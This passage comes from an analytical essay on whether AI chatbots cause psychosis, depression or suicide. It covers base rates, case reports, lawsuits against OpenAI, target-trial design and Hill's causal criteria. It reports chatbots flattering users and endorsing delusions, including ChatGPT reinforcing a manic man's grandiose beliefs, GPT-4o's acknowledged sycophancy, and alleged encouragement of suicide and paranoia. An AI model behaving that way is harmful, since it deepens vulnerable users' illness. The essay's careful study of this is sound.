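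But if heavy use had raised the number among vulnerable people only from 20 to 25, their probability would be 20%, and the same discovery would help the company. We can't tell whether a psychiatric history makes the chatbot more or less likely to have caused the harm until someone measures how much chatbot use changes the risk for people with that history. Nobody has done so reliably, yet both sides in the lawsuits described below treat the meaning of a plaintiff's history as obvious.

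### Background rates and the 560,000

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which is 560,000 people out of 800 million. To interpret this estimate, we would need the background rate, meaning how often the same people would show these signs without ChatGPT.

Nobody has measured how often chatbot users develop psychotic illness, but there are good estimates for people in general. *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17* (Jongsma, Turner and colleagues, 2019) combined studies from many countries and found about 26.6 new cases per 100,000 people per year. If ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users resembled the people in those studies, about 213,000 of them would develop a psychotic disorder each year, or more than 580 a day, even if ChatGPT had no effect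 on anyone.

Even if ChatGPT had no effect on psychosis, 213,000 of its users would be expected to become psychotic each year. True stories of people who used ChatGPT and then became psychotic are therefore inevitable, and some of these people will have used it heavily. If ChatGPT raised the rate by a tenth, there would be another 21,000 cases a year. This would be a serious harm, but newspaper readers would have no way of noticing the increase.

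It is tempting to compare OpenAI's percentage directly with a population rate, but the answer depends on the rate. Seventy users per 100,000 in a single week looks alarming beside 26.6 new cases per 100,000 in a whole year. Saha, Chant and colleagues (2005), however, in *A Systematic Review of the Prevalence of Schizophrenia*, found that about 460 people per 100,000 have schizophrenia at any given time. Beside that figure, 70 looks reassuringly low. Both comparisons are unsound, for several reasons:

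- **Signs and illnesses are different things.** OpenAI's figure may include people who have been ill for years, people reacting to a drug and people who are manic but not psychotic. Jongsma and colleagues counted only new illnesses. Many of the people in the schizophrenia figure will be well enough in a given week to show no signs, or will use ChatGPT only for recipes.
- **The detection is automated.** OpenAI accepts some false alarms so as to miss fewer real emergencies, and warns that its estimates may change materially. Suppose that 400,000 users really show signs, and the software catches 80% of them but also wrongly flags three in every 10,000 other users. It will flag 320,000 people correctly and about 240,000 wrongly, for a total of 560,000.
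- **The populations differ.** ChatGPT's users are not a random sample of humanity. Someone in the middle of an episode might write to a chatbot all night, or might be too unwell to use one at all.

A larger sample wouldn't solve these problems. People who don't use ChatGPT leave no conversations for OpenAI's software to examine, so this method can't provide a comparison group of non-users. The 0.07% figure is useful for estimating how many users may need help, and it is a good reason to make ChatGPT's replies safer, whatever caused the symptoms. But it is consistent with ChatGPT causing many psychotic episodes, a few, or none.

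### What one person's history can show

Without a reliable risk ratio, a doctor or a court has to rely more on the details of the case. Five kinds of evidence are especially useful, though each can also be explained without blaming the chatbot.

| Evidence | What would point to the chatbot | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| History before use | No earlier symptoms | First episodes often occur in people with no history |
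| Timing | Symptoms began after heavy use and grew with it | An unnoticed illness drove the use, as with Marcus |
| Stopping and resuming | Recovery after stopping, relapse after resuming | People lose interest as they recover and return as they relapse |
| Other causes | No drugs, bereavement or other likely trigger | Nobody recorded the trigger |
| Chat logs | The chatbot encouraged a belief or action before the person adopted it | The person would have adopted it anyway |

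Investigators of side effects from medicines value the third kind highly. If a rash fades whenever a patient stops taking a pill and returns whenever he resumes, the pattern is unlikely to be a coincidence. This kind of evidence is much less useful for a slow harm. If Denise has lost touch with her friends, deleting the app won't bring them back, so a lack of improvement wouldn't rule out the chatbot as a cause. It would also be wrong to make her resume use to see whether she got worse.

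#### A man with two possible causes

Sachin Shah and Hamilton Morrin had unusually good evidence for the case they describe in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, because the patient gave them a transcript. He was in his 30s, had no psychiatric history, and had used AI at home and at work for several years without trouble. After taking psilocybin (the drug in magic mushrooms), ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at a recreational event, he slept about five hours over six nights and came to believe that his brain had been perfected.

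He had no earlier illness, which is compatible with either the drugs or the chatbot being the cause. The timing favours the drugs, because the transcript begins after he took them, and his years of using AI without trouble suggest that a chatbot alone wasn't enough to make him ill. He also had gambling debts and stress at work, and was still grieving for a parent.

The transcript shows that ChatGPT reinforced the man's beliefs. It told him that he might be "at the frontier of human consciousness", and it played down the possibility that he was manic even after he reached hospital. It also gave some sensible advice, such as to sleep and not to leave his job without a plan. He may have asked for a more flattering style in a separate conversation that Shah and Morrin did not see, so even a long transcript can be incomplete.

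His care plan banned ChatGPT, and he improved over the next two weeks. But he was also taking an antipsychotic, sleeping again, seeing psychologists and staying away from drugs, so his recovery doesn't show what the ban contributed. Shah and Morrin consider his drug use the more likely cause of his illness and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative.

Better evidence supports the narrower claim that the chatbot helped delay his treatment. In the emergency department he refused the antipsychotic olanzapine and cited the chatbot's advice as an influence. But people with mania often refuse medicine because they feel well, and he refused olanzapine again weeks later in a private clinic, after his care plan had restricted chatbots. He might therefore have refused it the first time even without the chatbot's advice.

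### The collection of 185 harm reports

Morrin also led the analysis in *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use*. The Human Line Project, a support group for people affected by chatbots, collected the reports through a web form from August 2025 to February 2026. After the researchers removed duplicates and responses with too little detail, 185 accounts remained, 95 from people describing their own experience and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others. Clinicians read each account and found clear signs of delusions in 102 of them. In about half of those, they also found signs that the chatbot had endorsed the beliefs.

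Everyone who filled in the form already believed that a chatbot had done harm. People who became psychotic while using a chatbot but blamed something else had no reason to visit the site, and neither did people whom chatbots had helped. The collection is therefore useful for describing what can go wrong, but it can't show how often that happens or whether the chatbot was responsible.

The clinicians suspected a new mental illness in 45% of the accounts, but some of these illnesses may have existed before the chatbot use. The form for relatives and friends did not ask about earlier diagnoses, and only 9% of their accounts mentioned one, compared with 55% of the first-hand accounts. A new illness was also the apparent outcome 27 percentage points more often in the second-hand accounts. The clinicians agreed poorly about which illnesses were new.

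Respondents had used chatbots for a median of 12 months, which Morrin and colleagues take as a hint that risk may build up over time. Only 64 of the 185 accounts gave a duration, though, and the figure measures total use rather than the time before symptoms began. A man might use a chatbot for spreadsheets for eleven months and start discussing prophecies in the twelfth. We also can't tell whether 12 months is unusual without knowing how long similar users who stayed well had used chatbots.

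#### Why the cases cluster in mid-2025

The cluster of onsets between April and September 2025 is based on only the 86 accounts that dated the start of the harm. In April 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, and ChatGPT gained the ability to draw on earlier conversations. Both changes could plausibly have harmed people, and their timing fits the cluster.

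But the way the group collected reports could produce the same cluster. The form opened in August 2025, when people would still have remembered episodes from that summer clearly. Someone who fell ill in 2023 may have stopped looking for an explanation by then, while someone who fell ill in January 2026 had at most a few weeks to recognise the problem, find the group and write to it. Even if harm had occurred at a constant rate for three years, the reported cases would probably have peaked around the time the form opened. News stories could have sharpened that peak.

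Growth in use could also explain part of the rise. If one user in a million is harmed each quarter and the number of users grows from 400 million to 800 million, the number of people harmed each quarter grows from 400 to 800 with no change in the product. Researchers would need to divide the cases by the number of people using each model at the time, and only the companies have those user counts.

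### How courts put the question

Courts have to decide individual cases without waiting for better studies. Under the most basic legal test, but-for causation, a court decides whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's wrongful conduct. This resembles the counterfactual definition, but the alternative being compared is often different. If the complaint is about a defective design or a missing warning, the court has to consider what would have happened if the same person had used a safer chatbot, or had used this one after a proper warning. A research trial that compares two designs comes closer to answering that question than one that compares a chatbot with no chatbot, which doesn't answer it.

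In California, where many of the chatbot cases are pending, juries decide whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in causing the harm. Under the state's standard jury instructions, a substantial factor must be more than remote or trivial but need not be the only cause. Conduct usually doesn't qualify if the same harm would have occurred without it. This test suits harms with overlapping causes, because a jury can find that both an illness and a chatbot were substantial factors.

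A defendant must also take a victim as found. If a careless driver hits a man whose bones break easily, the driver is liable for every fracture, even if a healthier man would only have been bruised. A chatbot company therefore can't escape liability merely because a less vulnerable user would have been unharmed. But a defendant is responsible only for what it caused or made worse, so the company wouldn't have to pay for an illness the user already had.

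Suicide raises a separate difficulty because courts have traditionally treated it as an intervening act, a free decision that breaks the causal link between someone else's negligence and the death. But in *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court held that negligence can still count as the cause if it produced a mental illness that left the person unable to resist the impulse. A person who encourages a suicide may also be liable. Psychiatric Times' *The Psychiatrist's Preview of Legal Cases Against Big AI* (2026) cites the 2017 conviction of a young woman for involuntary manslaughter after she encouraged a friend to kill himself.

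#### One plaintiff with a history and one without

Two lawsuits against OpenAI show how differently these rules can apply. The accounts below come from the plaintiffs' side, and no court has yet tested them at trial.

Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation representing his parents, says he had no history of mental health problems. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), the family says he had used ChatGPT for nearly three years for topics such as homework, cameras and hiking routes. They allege that after he asked it about Stoicism in January 2026, it led him towards darker philosophy over three months and presented suicide in a harmful way. They also say police found no history of mental illness or family conflict, and named prolonged exposure to AI-generated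 philosophical discussion as a contributing factor.

If these allegations are true, the most obvious rival explanation is missing, and the conversations changed before his death. But teenagers can hide distress from their parents, and a boy who was already becoming depressed might have been drawn to bleak philosophy. The family's strongest evidence is likely to be the order of the messages, especially whether the chatbot raised the darkest ideas before he did.

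Michael Lines, a 34-year-old Californian, survived a suicide attempt in March 2025. Doctors had diagnosed him with bipolar disorder the year before, and he had suffered a brain injury in 2013. In Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), his lawyers allege that his chatbot use grew from once or twice a month to several times a week, that his messages became religious and disjointed, and that GPT-4o encouraged his belief that he was Jesus Christ. They call GPT-4o's design a substantial factor in his suicide attempt.

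According to the complaint's timeline, Lines had a manic episode on a flight in February 2025, before he sent the March messages saying he was Christ. His increasingly disjointed messages before the flight could have been an early symptom of that episode. The claim that the chatbot worsened or prolonged his illness is therefore stronger than the claim that it started it. His lawyers also use his diagnosis against OpenAI, arguing that the company should have foreseen a special danger to people like him. The rule that defendants must take their victims as they find them supports his lawyers, provided they can show that the chatbot made a difference to his illness.

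Intervening acts could be a smaller obstacle for Lines than for the Habibs. If Lines was delusional, his lawyers can argue that he did not decide freely. In the Habibs' case, OpenAI might argue that a boy with no mental illness made his own choice, although his parents can reply that he was only 15 and that the chatbot encouraged him.

Lines's lawyers misuse population figures in two places. They calculate that 0.07% of 800 million users is about 800,000 people, when it is 560,000. They also infer that GPT-4o probably gave unsafe replies in about 73% of critical mental health conversations. They base this on the score of an earlier version of GPT-5 on a test of deliberately difficult conversations, although OpenAI had warned that error rates on such tests don't represent ordinary use. The lawyers hardly need either number to show how the chatbot replied to Lines, because they have his messages.

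#### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI has disputed causation most publicly in the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents sued after his suicide. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company told the court that his full chat history shows his death "was not caused by ChatGPT". It said he had described recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. TechSpot reports that OpenAI also attributed his death at least partly to his misuse of ChatGPT.

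Years of suicidal thoughts would be important evidence because they make it more likely that he would have died without the chatbot. But they don't establish that he would have, and the chatbot could still have made a dangerous situation worse. The 100 referrals show that ChatGPT often gave appropriate advice, but they don't settle the question either, because his parents' claim concerns what else it told him.

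In cases of psychosis, forensic psychiatrist Joe Simpson expects companies to argue first that heavy use was a symptom of an illness that arose independently. He told Psychiatric Times that expert witnesses should find it fairly easy to describe symptoms and reach a diagnosis, but harder to establish causation, because so little research exists. Plaintiffs' and defendants' experts will probably have to argue causation case by case.

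One set of conversations can also raise several causal questions. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. His estate claims that neither death would have happened without his relationship with the chatbot. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April 2026 a federal judge allowed the estate's suit to continue alongside a separate suit on behalf of his mother's estate. The judge reasoned in part that whether the chatbot caused her death is not necessarily the same question as whether it caused the suicide. He did not decide either question.

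#### Where the cases stand

Two verdicts against social media companies in early 2026 have encouraged plaintiffs. Psychiatric Times reports that a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million in a personal injury case against Meta and Google over the addictive design of Instagram and YouTube. In New Mexico, the state won a $375 million penalty against Meta for concealing risks to children. Neither case involved a chatbot, and only the first required a jury to decide what had harmed a particular person.

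States are now trying the second approach against OpenAI. Eight state attorneys general sued the company on 14 October 2026. Their main charge, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety. The suits include suicide and delusions as examples of harm. But a state can generally win a case about misleading claims without proving why any one user became ill, so a victory would provide little evidence about causation.

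The growing number of private cases has not settled the question either. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that a San Francisco court agreed in February to coordinate 12 of them. By 1 December there were 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), and the parties were still disputing whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI says it is a service, which would take it outside the stricter rules of product liability. The parties in an earlier case against Character.AI's developer, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, settled before the court ruled on the merits, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*.

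Most of these lawsuits involve a death, an attempted suicide or a psychotic episode, along with messages that lawyers can quote. Someone like Denise, with a year of kind messages and a diagnosis of depression, would have a much harder case. In some places, a court might dismiss it before considering causation. Mondaq describes an online gambling case in which a federal court dismissed addiction claims because New York's product liability law requires a physical injury.

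## What evidence would establish that a system caused the harm

Denise's doctor, her sister and any court could better judge what caused her harm if the right study existed. Nobody could run that study in full, because it would mean assigning lonely people to years of nightly conversation with a chatbot. But epidemiologists often describe the trial they would run if they could, called a target trial, and then imitate it using records of what people chose to do. *Target Trial Emulation in Observational Research* credits Hernán and Robins with a two-step method, which is to write the trial's protocol and then match each part of it to the available data. The match is never perfect, but the protocol makes it easy to see where the data fall short.

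A protocol for Denise's case might look like this.

| Part of the protocol | The trial one would run | An imitation using real users |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Adults, many of them lonely, who are not depressed and have never used a chatbot for company | The same kind of people, recruited before they start |
| Chatbot use | An hour every evening with one named system | Logs of time, topic and model version |
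| Baseline | Carrying on as usual without a companion chatbot | People who don't start, with surveys of how they spend their evenings |
| Assignment | By chance | Adjustment for loneliness, mood, sleep and recent events, all measured before the first conversation |
| Start of follow-up | The day of assignment | The day of the first conversation, or a matched date for non-users |
| Outcome | New depression, diagnosed by an interviewer who doesn't know who used the chatbot | Monthly questionnaires, plus diagnoses and prescriptions in health records |
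| Length | Two years | Two years, including everyone who quits |

To get measurements from before the first conversation, researchers could survey a large panel of non-users every month. Each month, some would start using a chatbot, and the researchers could compare these new users with similar people who had not started. Each month's comparison would imitate a small trial, and the researchers could combine the results.

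A mistake in choosing the start of follow-up can reverse a study's result. Suppose that 1,000 people start using a harmless chatbot, and that 120 of them become depressed during the year and quit. A researcher who compares people who used it for a full year with non-users will find no depression among the 880 who remain, against 12% of the non-users. The chatbot seems to prevent depression because anyone who became depressed quit and was not counted as a year-long user. Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias, and *Development of the TrAnsparent ReportinG of observational studies Emulating a Target trial* lists it among the errors that the target trial framework avoids. Researchers can avoid it by putting people into groups on the first day, using only what is known on that day. People's use will still change afterwards, as Denise's did, so the analysis has to weight people to account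 for how their mood and their use affect each other.

Researchers can collect some of this evidence without a company's help, since users can export their own chats and health services hold diagnoses. But only the company knows which model version a user was talking to at a given time, what the chatbot remembered, which users were in its internal experiments, and how many people opened an account and then left. The research that MIT Media Lab did with OpenAI covered millions of ChatGPT interactions, but chat logs don't record how a user was doing before the first message or whether they saw a doctor after the last one. Someone, probably a third party that neither sells chatbots nor treats patients, would have to link company data and health records for the same people, with their consent.

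### Four ways to count use

"An hour every evening" is a simple measure of use because researchers can assign it in a study. Real use is irregular, and researchers can add it up in several ways. The following examples show three invented people's use over one year.

| Pattern of use | Total hours | Hours in December | Longest run of daily use |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour every day | 365 | 31 | 365 days |
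| Eight hours every Saturday and Sunday | 832 | about 70 | 2 days |
| Nothing until December, then five hours a day | 155 | 155 | 31 days |

Each of them is the heaviest user on a different measure. If people with the weekend pattern tend to fall ill, total use will look harmful and unbroken use protective. If people with the December pattern tend to fall ill instead, recent use will look harmful and total use protective.

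These measures correspond to different ideas about how the harm works. Total use makes sense if every hour does a little lasting damage, as when each evening in is one fewer evening spent making friends. Recent use makes sense if the effect wears off. The longest unbroken run would matter if people recover during breaks. The fourth possibility is a delay, in which use does no visible damage until months later. All but the unbroken run are special cases of one formula, in which exposure on day *t* is a weighted sum of past use:

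E(t) = Σ w(t − s) · U(s).

U(s) is the number of hours of use on an earlier day *s*, and *w* is the weight given to each of those hours, depending on how many days ago they were. If *w* is always 1, the formula gives total use. If *w* is 1 for the last 30 days and 0 before that, it gives recent use. If *w* is 0 for the last six months and 1 before that, it allows for a delay between use and harm.

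Recent use is the measure most exposed to early-symptom bias. It can also understate harm if people stop chatting when they become too ill. Researchers should choose their main measure before they see the results, because trying several raises the risk of a false alarm. If a chatbot is harmless and researchers test four unrelated measures of its use, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, they have about a 19% chance of getting at least one.

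People's purpose in using chatbots changes too. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 331 people were still using chatbots a year later. Of these, 173 described their relationship with the chatbot in terms of companionship at the start, and 217 at the end. A study that recorded purpose only on the first day would have misclassified many of the later companionship users.

### How many people a rare harm requires

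Suppose that an illness affects 1 in 1,000 people a year without the chatbot and 2 in 1,000 with it. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With p₁ = 0.001 and p₂ = 0.002, the study needs about 23,500 people per group, or 47,000 in all, followed for a year. If a fifth drop out, it has to start with nearly 59,000.

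None of the trials described so far was nearly large enough to reliably detect a doubled risk of psychotic illness. The French trial was the largest, with about 6,200 people per group. If chatbot use doubled the risk, we would expect about one case in the chatbot group and half a case in the other over the trial's 28 days. Even if the trial had lasted a year, it would have had only about a 30% chance of detecting the difference. A trial of 1,000 people in which nobody becomes psychotic is compatible with a true risk as high as 3 in 1,000. A trial of a few thousand people that finds no serious harm therefore rules out only common serious harms.

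Psychosis is rarer still, with a background rate of 26.6 new cases per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, detecting a doubling would take about 88,000 people per group, and detecting a 10% rise would take about six million per group. Only company logs linked to national health records could cover that many people.

A case-control study is much cheaper than following chatbot users until some fall ill. Researchers find people who have recently fallen ill and similar people who haven't, then compare their earlier chatbot use. If 10% of the healthy group were heavy users and heavy use doubles the odds of illness, about 280 people in each group are enough to detect the difference. Relying on memory could bias the comparison, because someone looking for the cause of a breakdown will recall her chatbot use more thoroughly than someone who has had no reason to think about it. Exported chat logs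 would largely solve this problem, but vulnerable people may still be more likely to become heavy users, and early symptoms may increase use before anyone recognizes the illness. The study would therefore also need a record of when the illness really began.

### When the company changes the chatbot

Companies sometimes change many people's chatbot use on a single day for reasons unrelated to any one user's health, for example by withdrawing a model. This creates a natural experiment in which self-selection and reverse causation are much less of a problem, because no user's depression caused the change.

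Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors may be the best opportunity so far to test whether a chatbot caused harm. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would end such chat for users under 18 by 25 November 2025, after limiting them to two hours a day. Researchers could compare how mental health changed over the following year among 17-year-old users, who lost access, and 18-year-old users, who kept it. The two groups are so close in age that they should otherwise be much alike.

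Teenagers could get around the change, though. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) notes that the platform enforces its age limits weakly and that a false age is easy to give. Teenagers could also move to another chatbot. If only one in ten of the 17-year-olds in a survey stopped using chatbots, the average effect would be a tenth of the effect on those who stopped, and the survey would need a hundred times as many people to detect it as it would if all of them had stopped.

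Research on school phone bans shows what such a study might look like. *Youth Mental Health and School Smartphone Bans* uses a national survey of about 11,500 American teenagers a year to compare states that adopted bans with states that did not. By autumn 2025, 21 states were enforcing a ban. The paper finds no evidence so far that the bans improved students' mental health, but calls its results preliminary because so little time has passed. A similar study of chatbot restrictions would need at least as much time, because slow-developing harm would also be slow to fade.

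When a chatbot is updated or retired, researchers can compare versions, but a new version usually differs in several ways. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) ran 14 scripted emotional conversations on three OpenAI models and used software to score 2,100 replies. Users had complained that GPT-4o's successors were colder, but the models' empathy scores hardly differed. GPT-5-mini was better than GPT-4o at noticing a crisis (9.20 against 8.41 out of 10) and slightly worse at avoiding unsafe advice (9.28 against 9.70). If users' health had improved after such a switch, we couldn't tell which difference was responsible, and differences with opposite effects might cancel each other out. The study measured replies, not effects on users, and GPT-5-mini is a smaller version of GPT-5.

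Outages are less useful for studying slow harm because a few hours is too short for someone to rebuild a social life. *AI Downtime as Digital Disruption*, a working paper on ChatGPT's December 2024 outage, uses Reddit discussions to study how people rely on the system rather than whether it harms them.

#### What happened after past disruptions

Replika removed erotic role-play on 3 February 2023, after Italy's data protection authority had ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) examined 12,793 posts in Replika forums from that January and February. Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 of 3,072 before the change to 63 of 9,721 afterwards (0.13% to 0.65%). Negative posts also increased more than they had around the same date a year earlier or around a later update.

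However, the number of posts per day quadrupled, so many of the people posting afterwards had probably not posted before. De Freitas and colleagues accept that this comparison can't establish causation. They then ran experiments in which users of companion apps imagined an update, but people's predictions of how they would feel are weaker evidence than what happens to them.

Later research covers more events. Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Disrupted Companionship*, list 30 disruptions between February 2023 and May 2026, from complete shutdowns to stricter filters. They analysed 19 of them using 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments, from 90 days before each change to 14 days after. Their method, an interrupted time series, continues the earlier trend and asks how far the later data depart from it. Leaving out the terms for background changes in three unrelated forums, the model is

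expected level on day t = a + b·t + θ·D + ψ·D·t,

where D is 0 before the change and 1 from that day on, and *t* is 0 on the day of the change. So θ is the sudden jump and ψ is the change in the slope.

For an average disruption, the odds that a post expressed anxiety jumped by 10%, stress by 6% and suicidal thoughts by 11.5%, though the interval for suicidal thoughts includes zero. If 2% of posts had expressed suicidal thoughts before, the share would rise to about 2.2%. Stress then seemed to ease. Changes that took away something users relied on for the relationship raised suicidal expression by 46% more than other changes did (interval about 10% to 91%).

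Do and colleagues chose most of these events partly because users had visibly objected to them, so their results were almost certain to show some distress. The results are better evidence about which disruptions hurt most than about how much an ordinary update hurts.

Other studies describe the distress more closely. Huiqian Lai's *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) covers the protests when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025. According to The Decoder, she analysed 1,482 posts made by 381 accounts over nine days and found reactions like grief for a dead friend. *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (Munira and Manikonda, 2026) matched 210,840 reviews of Character.AI to the app version in use at the time. Ratings rose and fell with new versions, but people also gave one star for advertisements and failed logins.

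No completed study seems to have measured the same users' mental health before and after one of these changes. Zhang and colleagues' second survey, which ran from August 2025 to May 2026, happened to span Character.AI's restriction, but all its participants were adults.

### Grief, withdrawal and relief

Even a study that measured the right people could reach the wrong conclusion, because distress after a chatbot disappears doesn't show how using it affected them. People often feel terrible for weeks after they quit smoking, even though smoking was bad for them, and they can feel just as bad after the death of a friend they were never addicted to. Someone who loses a chatbot may be going through withdrawal, grief, or both.

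KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* describes a boy who became despondent when his mother took away his phone. After his death, she came to see his despondency as a mix of withdrawal and grief. A critic of chatbots could cite it as evidence of dependence, while a defender could cite it as evidence of how much comfort he had lost.

What happens later tells us more. The comparison in this table is with similar people who kept their chatbot.

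| First weeks after losing it | A year later | Most natural reading |
|---|---|---|
| Worse | Better | Use had been doing harm, and stopping was painful |
| Worse | No different | The loss hurt, but use had made little lasting difference |
| Worse | Still worse | Use had been helping, or the loss itself did lasting damage |
| No different | Better | Use had been doing harm, without much attachment |

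The two weeks studied by Do and colleagues cover only the first column. Even a full year could miss harm that remains after a person stops using the chatbot. Denise, for example, might not regain the friends she lost, and she would then be in the second row even though the chatbot had harmed her.

One way round this may be to compare people who started before a change with people who started after it, since the later group has not had to give anything up. *The Environment and Disease* (Hill, 1965) describes a nickel refinery in South Wales whose workers had died of nasal and lung cancer far more often than other people. In 1923, before anyone had recognised the danger, the refinery changed some of its processes. None of the men who joined after that year developed nasal cancer, and they had no excess of lung cancer.

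Chatbot researchers could do the same by comparing the first year of people who join an app just after it becomes less flattering with the first year of people who joined a year earlier. The newer users can't miss the old version because they never used it. The two years will differ in other ways, so the study should also track new users of a rival app that did not change.

### Hill's nine considerations

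Austin Bradford Hill, who helped show that smoking causes lung cancer, used the refinery as an example in a lecture on when an association justifies a conclusion about cause. He offered nine things to consider, and people have used them as a checklist ever since. Phillips and Goodman (2004) complain in *The missed lessons of Sir Austin Bradford Hill* that he explicitly said no set of rules could decide the matter. Several of the nine considerations can mislead when the harm is slow and people choose their own exposure.

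Hill's first consideration was the strength of the association. Heavy smokers died of lung cancer at 20 to 30 times the rate of non-smokers, and Hill thought that anything else that could explain such a gap would be easy to spot. Smokers' death rate from coronary thrombosis was at most double that of non-smokers, a difference that diet or lack of exercise might much more easily explain. The associations between chatbot use and psychological harm are mostly weaker than that. But Hill also warned against dismissing weak associations, and a chatbot that badly harmed a few vulnerable people would produce one.

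His second consideration is consistency, and he valued agreement between different methods much more than repetition of the same one. He described a study that asked ulcer patients about recent domestic crises and compared them with hernia patients. A man whose wife has just left him still has to go to hospital with a perforated ulcer, but he may put off having his hernia repaired. The hernia patients could therefore report too few crises, however often the study was repeated. Similarly, ten more surveys of current chatbot users would contain the same self-selection. The link between chatbots and loneliness is more convincing because a panel study, an analysis of Reddit posts and the French trial all found it, though other trials found no effect.

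Specificity helped establish the cause in the refinery, where the excess was confined to particular cancers in particular workers. Loneliness and depression have too many causes for us to expect similar specificity. Delusions about AI are specific to chatbots only in their theme.

Hill framed temporality as the question "which is the cart and which the horse?" and thought it especially relevant to diseases that develop slowly. A peculiar diet might cause a disease, or the early disease might cause the peculiar diet. Marcus's sleepless nights with his chatbot could likewise be a cause of his condition or an early effect of it.

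Of Hill's nine considerations, the fifth, a dose-response pattern, is probably the most misleading here. Lung cancer deaths rose steadily with the number of cigarettes smoked, which Hill considered strong evidence. But use of a harmless chatbot could show the same pattern. Suppose very lonely people use it for three hours a day and 30% become depressed, slightly lonely people use it for one hour and 15% do, and everyone else uses it for ten minutes and 5% do. Depression rises with use, but only because the people most prone to it use the chatbot most. Randomly assigning how long people use the chatbot would avoid this error.

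Plausibility depends on what people know at the time. Hill recalled a nineteenth-century essayist who thought it absurd that a ship's passenger could catch typhus from vermin. With chatbots, too much is plausible. We can easily believe that nightly conversation crowds out friends, or that it comforts people enough to go and see them.

Coherence means that the claim fits what is already known about the illness. Lung cancer had risen along with smoking, and a large rise in depression or psychosis since chatbots became popular would at least fit the claim that chatbots cause harm. But many other things have changed since 2022, and a rise of a few percent could easily go unnoticed in national figures.

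Hill thought that experiments might provide the strongest support. For example, one could reduce the dust in a workshop and see whether fewer people fall ill. For chatbots, that means running longer trials and following users after product changes for long enough to detect slow-developing harm. Hill's last consideration is analogy: after thalidomide, he would have accepted weaker evidence that another drug caused harm in pregnancy. Analogy is the easiest consideration to abuse, because critics can compare chatbots to gambling machines and companies can compare them to pets.

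### Results that would settle the question

For Hill, the nine considerations served a single question: is any other explanation of the facts as good as cause and effect? No single study of chatbots could exclude every alternative, but the following results together would leave very little else:

- People who start using a particular system heavily become depressed more often than equally lonely people who don't, and the gap remains when researchers ignore use in the months before the first symptoms.
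- Regular users whom a trial randomly assigns to a daily limit are better off after a year than users without one.
- People who join after the company changes the suspected feature do better in their first year than people who joined before.
- Heavy users were not already getting worse before they started. If later chatbot use "predicts" depression from the year before it began, something other than the chatbot is at work.

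Each of these has a different weakness. Hidden differences could explain the first, disappointment at not having a limit or relief at having one could affect the second, and other events that year could explain the third. These errors are unlikely to all point the same way and be about the same size.

Showing that a system did not cause harm would also take positive evidence. Hill complained that researchers far too often read "no significant difference" as no difference. A year-long trial among heavy, lonely users would count heavily against the claim of harm if its confidence interval were narrow enough to exclude any harm worth worrying about. So would large studies in which the association between use and illness disappeared once researchers dated illnesses from the first symptoms. These results would apply only to the system, type of use and kind of harm studied, so evidence that a chatbot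 doesn't cause depression in adults wouldn't rule out that it prolongs psychosis.

### Different decisions, different thresholds

Hill held that a scientific claim should depend on the evidence alone, but that a decision to act should also depend on the consequences of being wrong. He would restrict a drug for morning sickness on "relatively slight evidence", but would want very strong evidence before making people give up cigarettes or foods they liked. *Causality and the Interpretation of Epidemiologic Evidence* similarly says that a government might ban an unimportant food additive on weak evidence.

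The reasoning fits into one line. Let *p* be the probability that a chatbot feature is harmful, L the loss that acting would prevent if it is, and C the cost of acting. Acting is worthwhile when

pL > C, or p > C / L.

Suppose L is 50 in some common unit. A warning label that imposes a burden of 1 is worth having if there is more than a 2% chance that the feature is harmful. Withdrawing the chatbot from everyone might impose a burden of 30, counting lost comfort and the distress of losing it, and would need a probability above 60%. These numbers are invented, and people will disagree about the real ones, but the same evidence can justify a warning without justifying withdrawal.

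Damages require different evidence, because a court has to decide whether the chatbot harmed one particular person. Suppose we were 90% sure that a chatbot raises the risk of depression by half. That might be enough for a cautious scientific claim and more than enough for a warning. If the chatbot does raise the risk that much, the usual formula gives a 33% probability that it caused a particular user's depression. Allowing for our 10% doubt lowers the probability to about 30%, well short of more likely than not. Evidence from her own chat log and medical history would have to make up the difference. Hill thought slight evidence could be enough to restrict a morning-sickness drug, but the court in *Daubert* required families seeking damages over such a drug to show that it more than doubled the risk.

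#### Acting now or waiting

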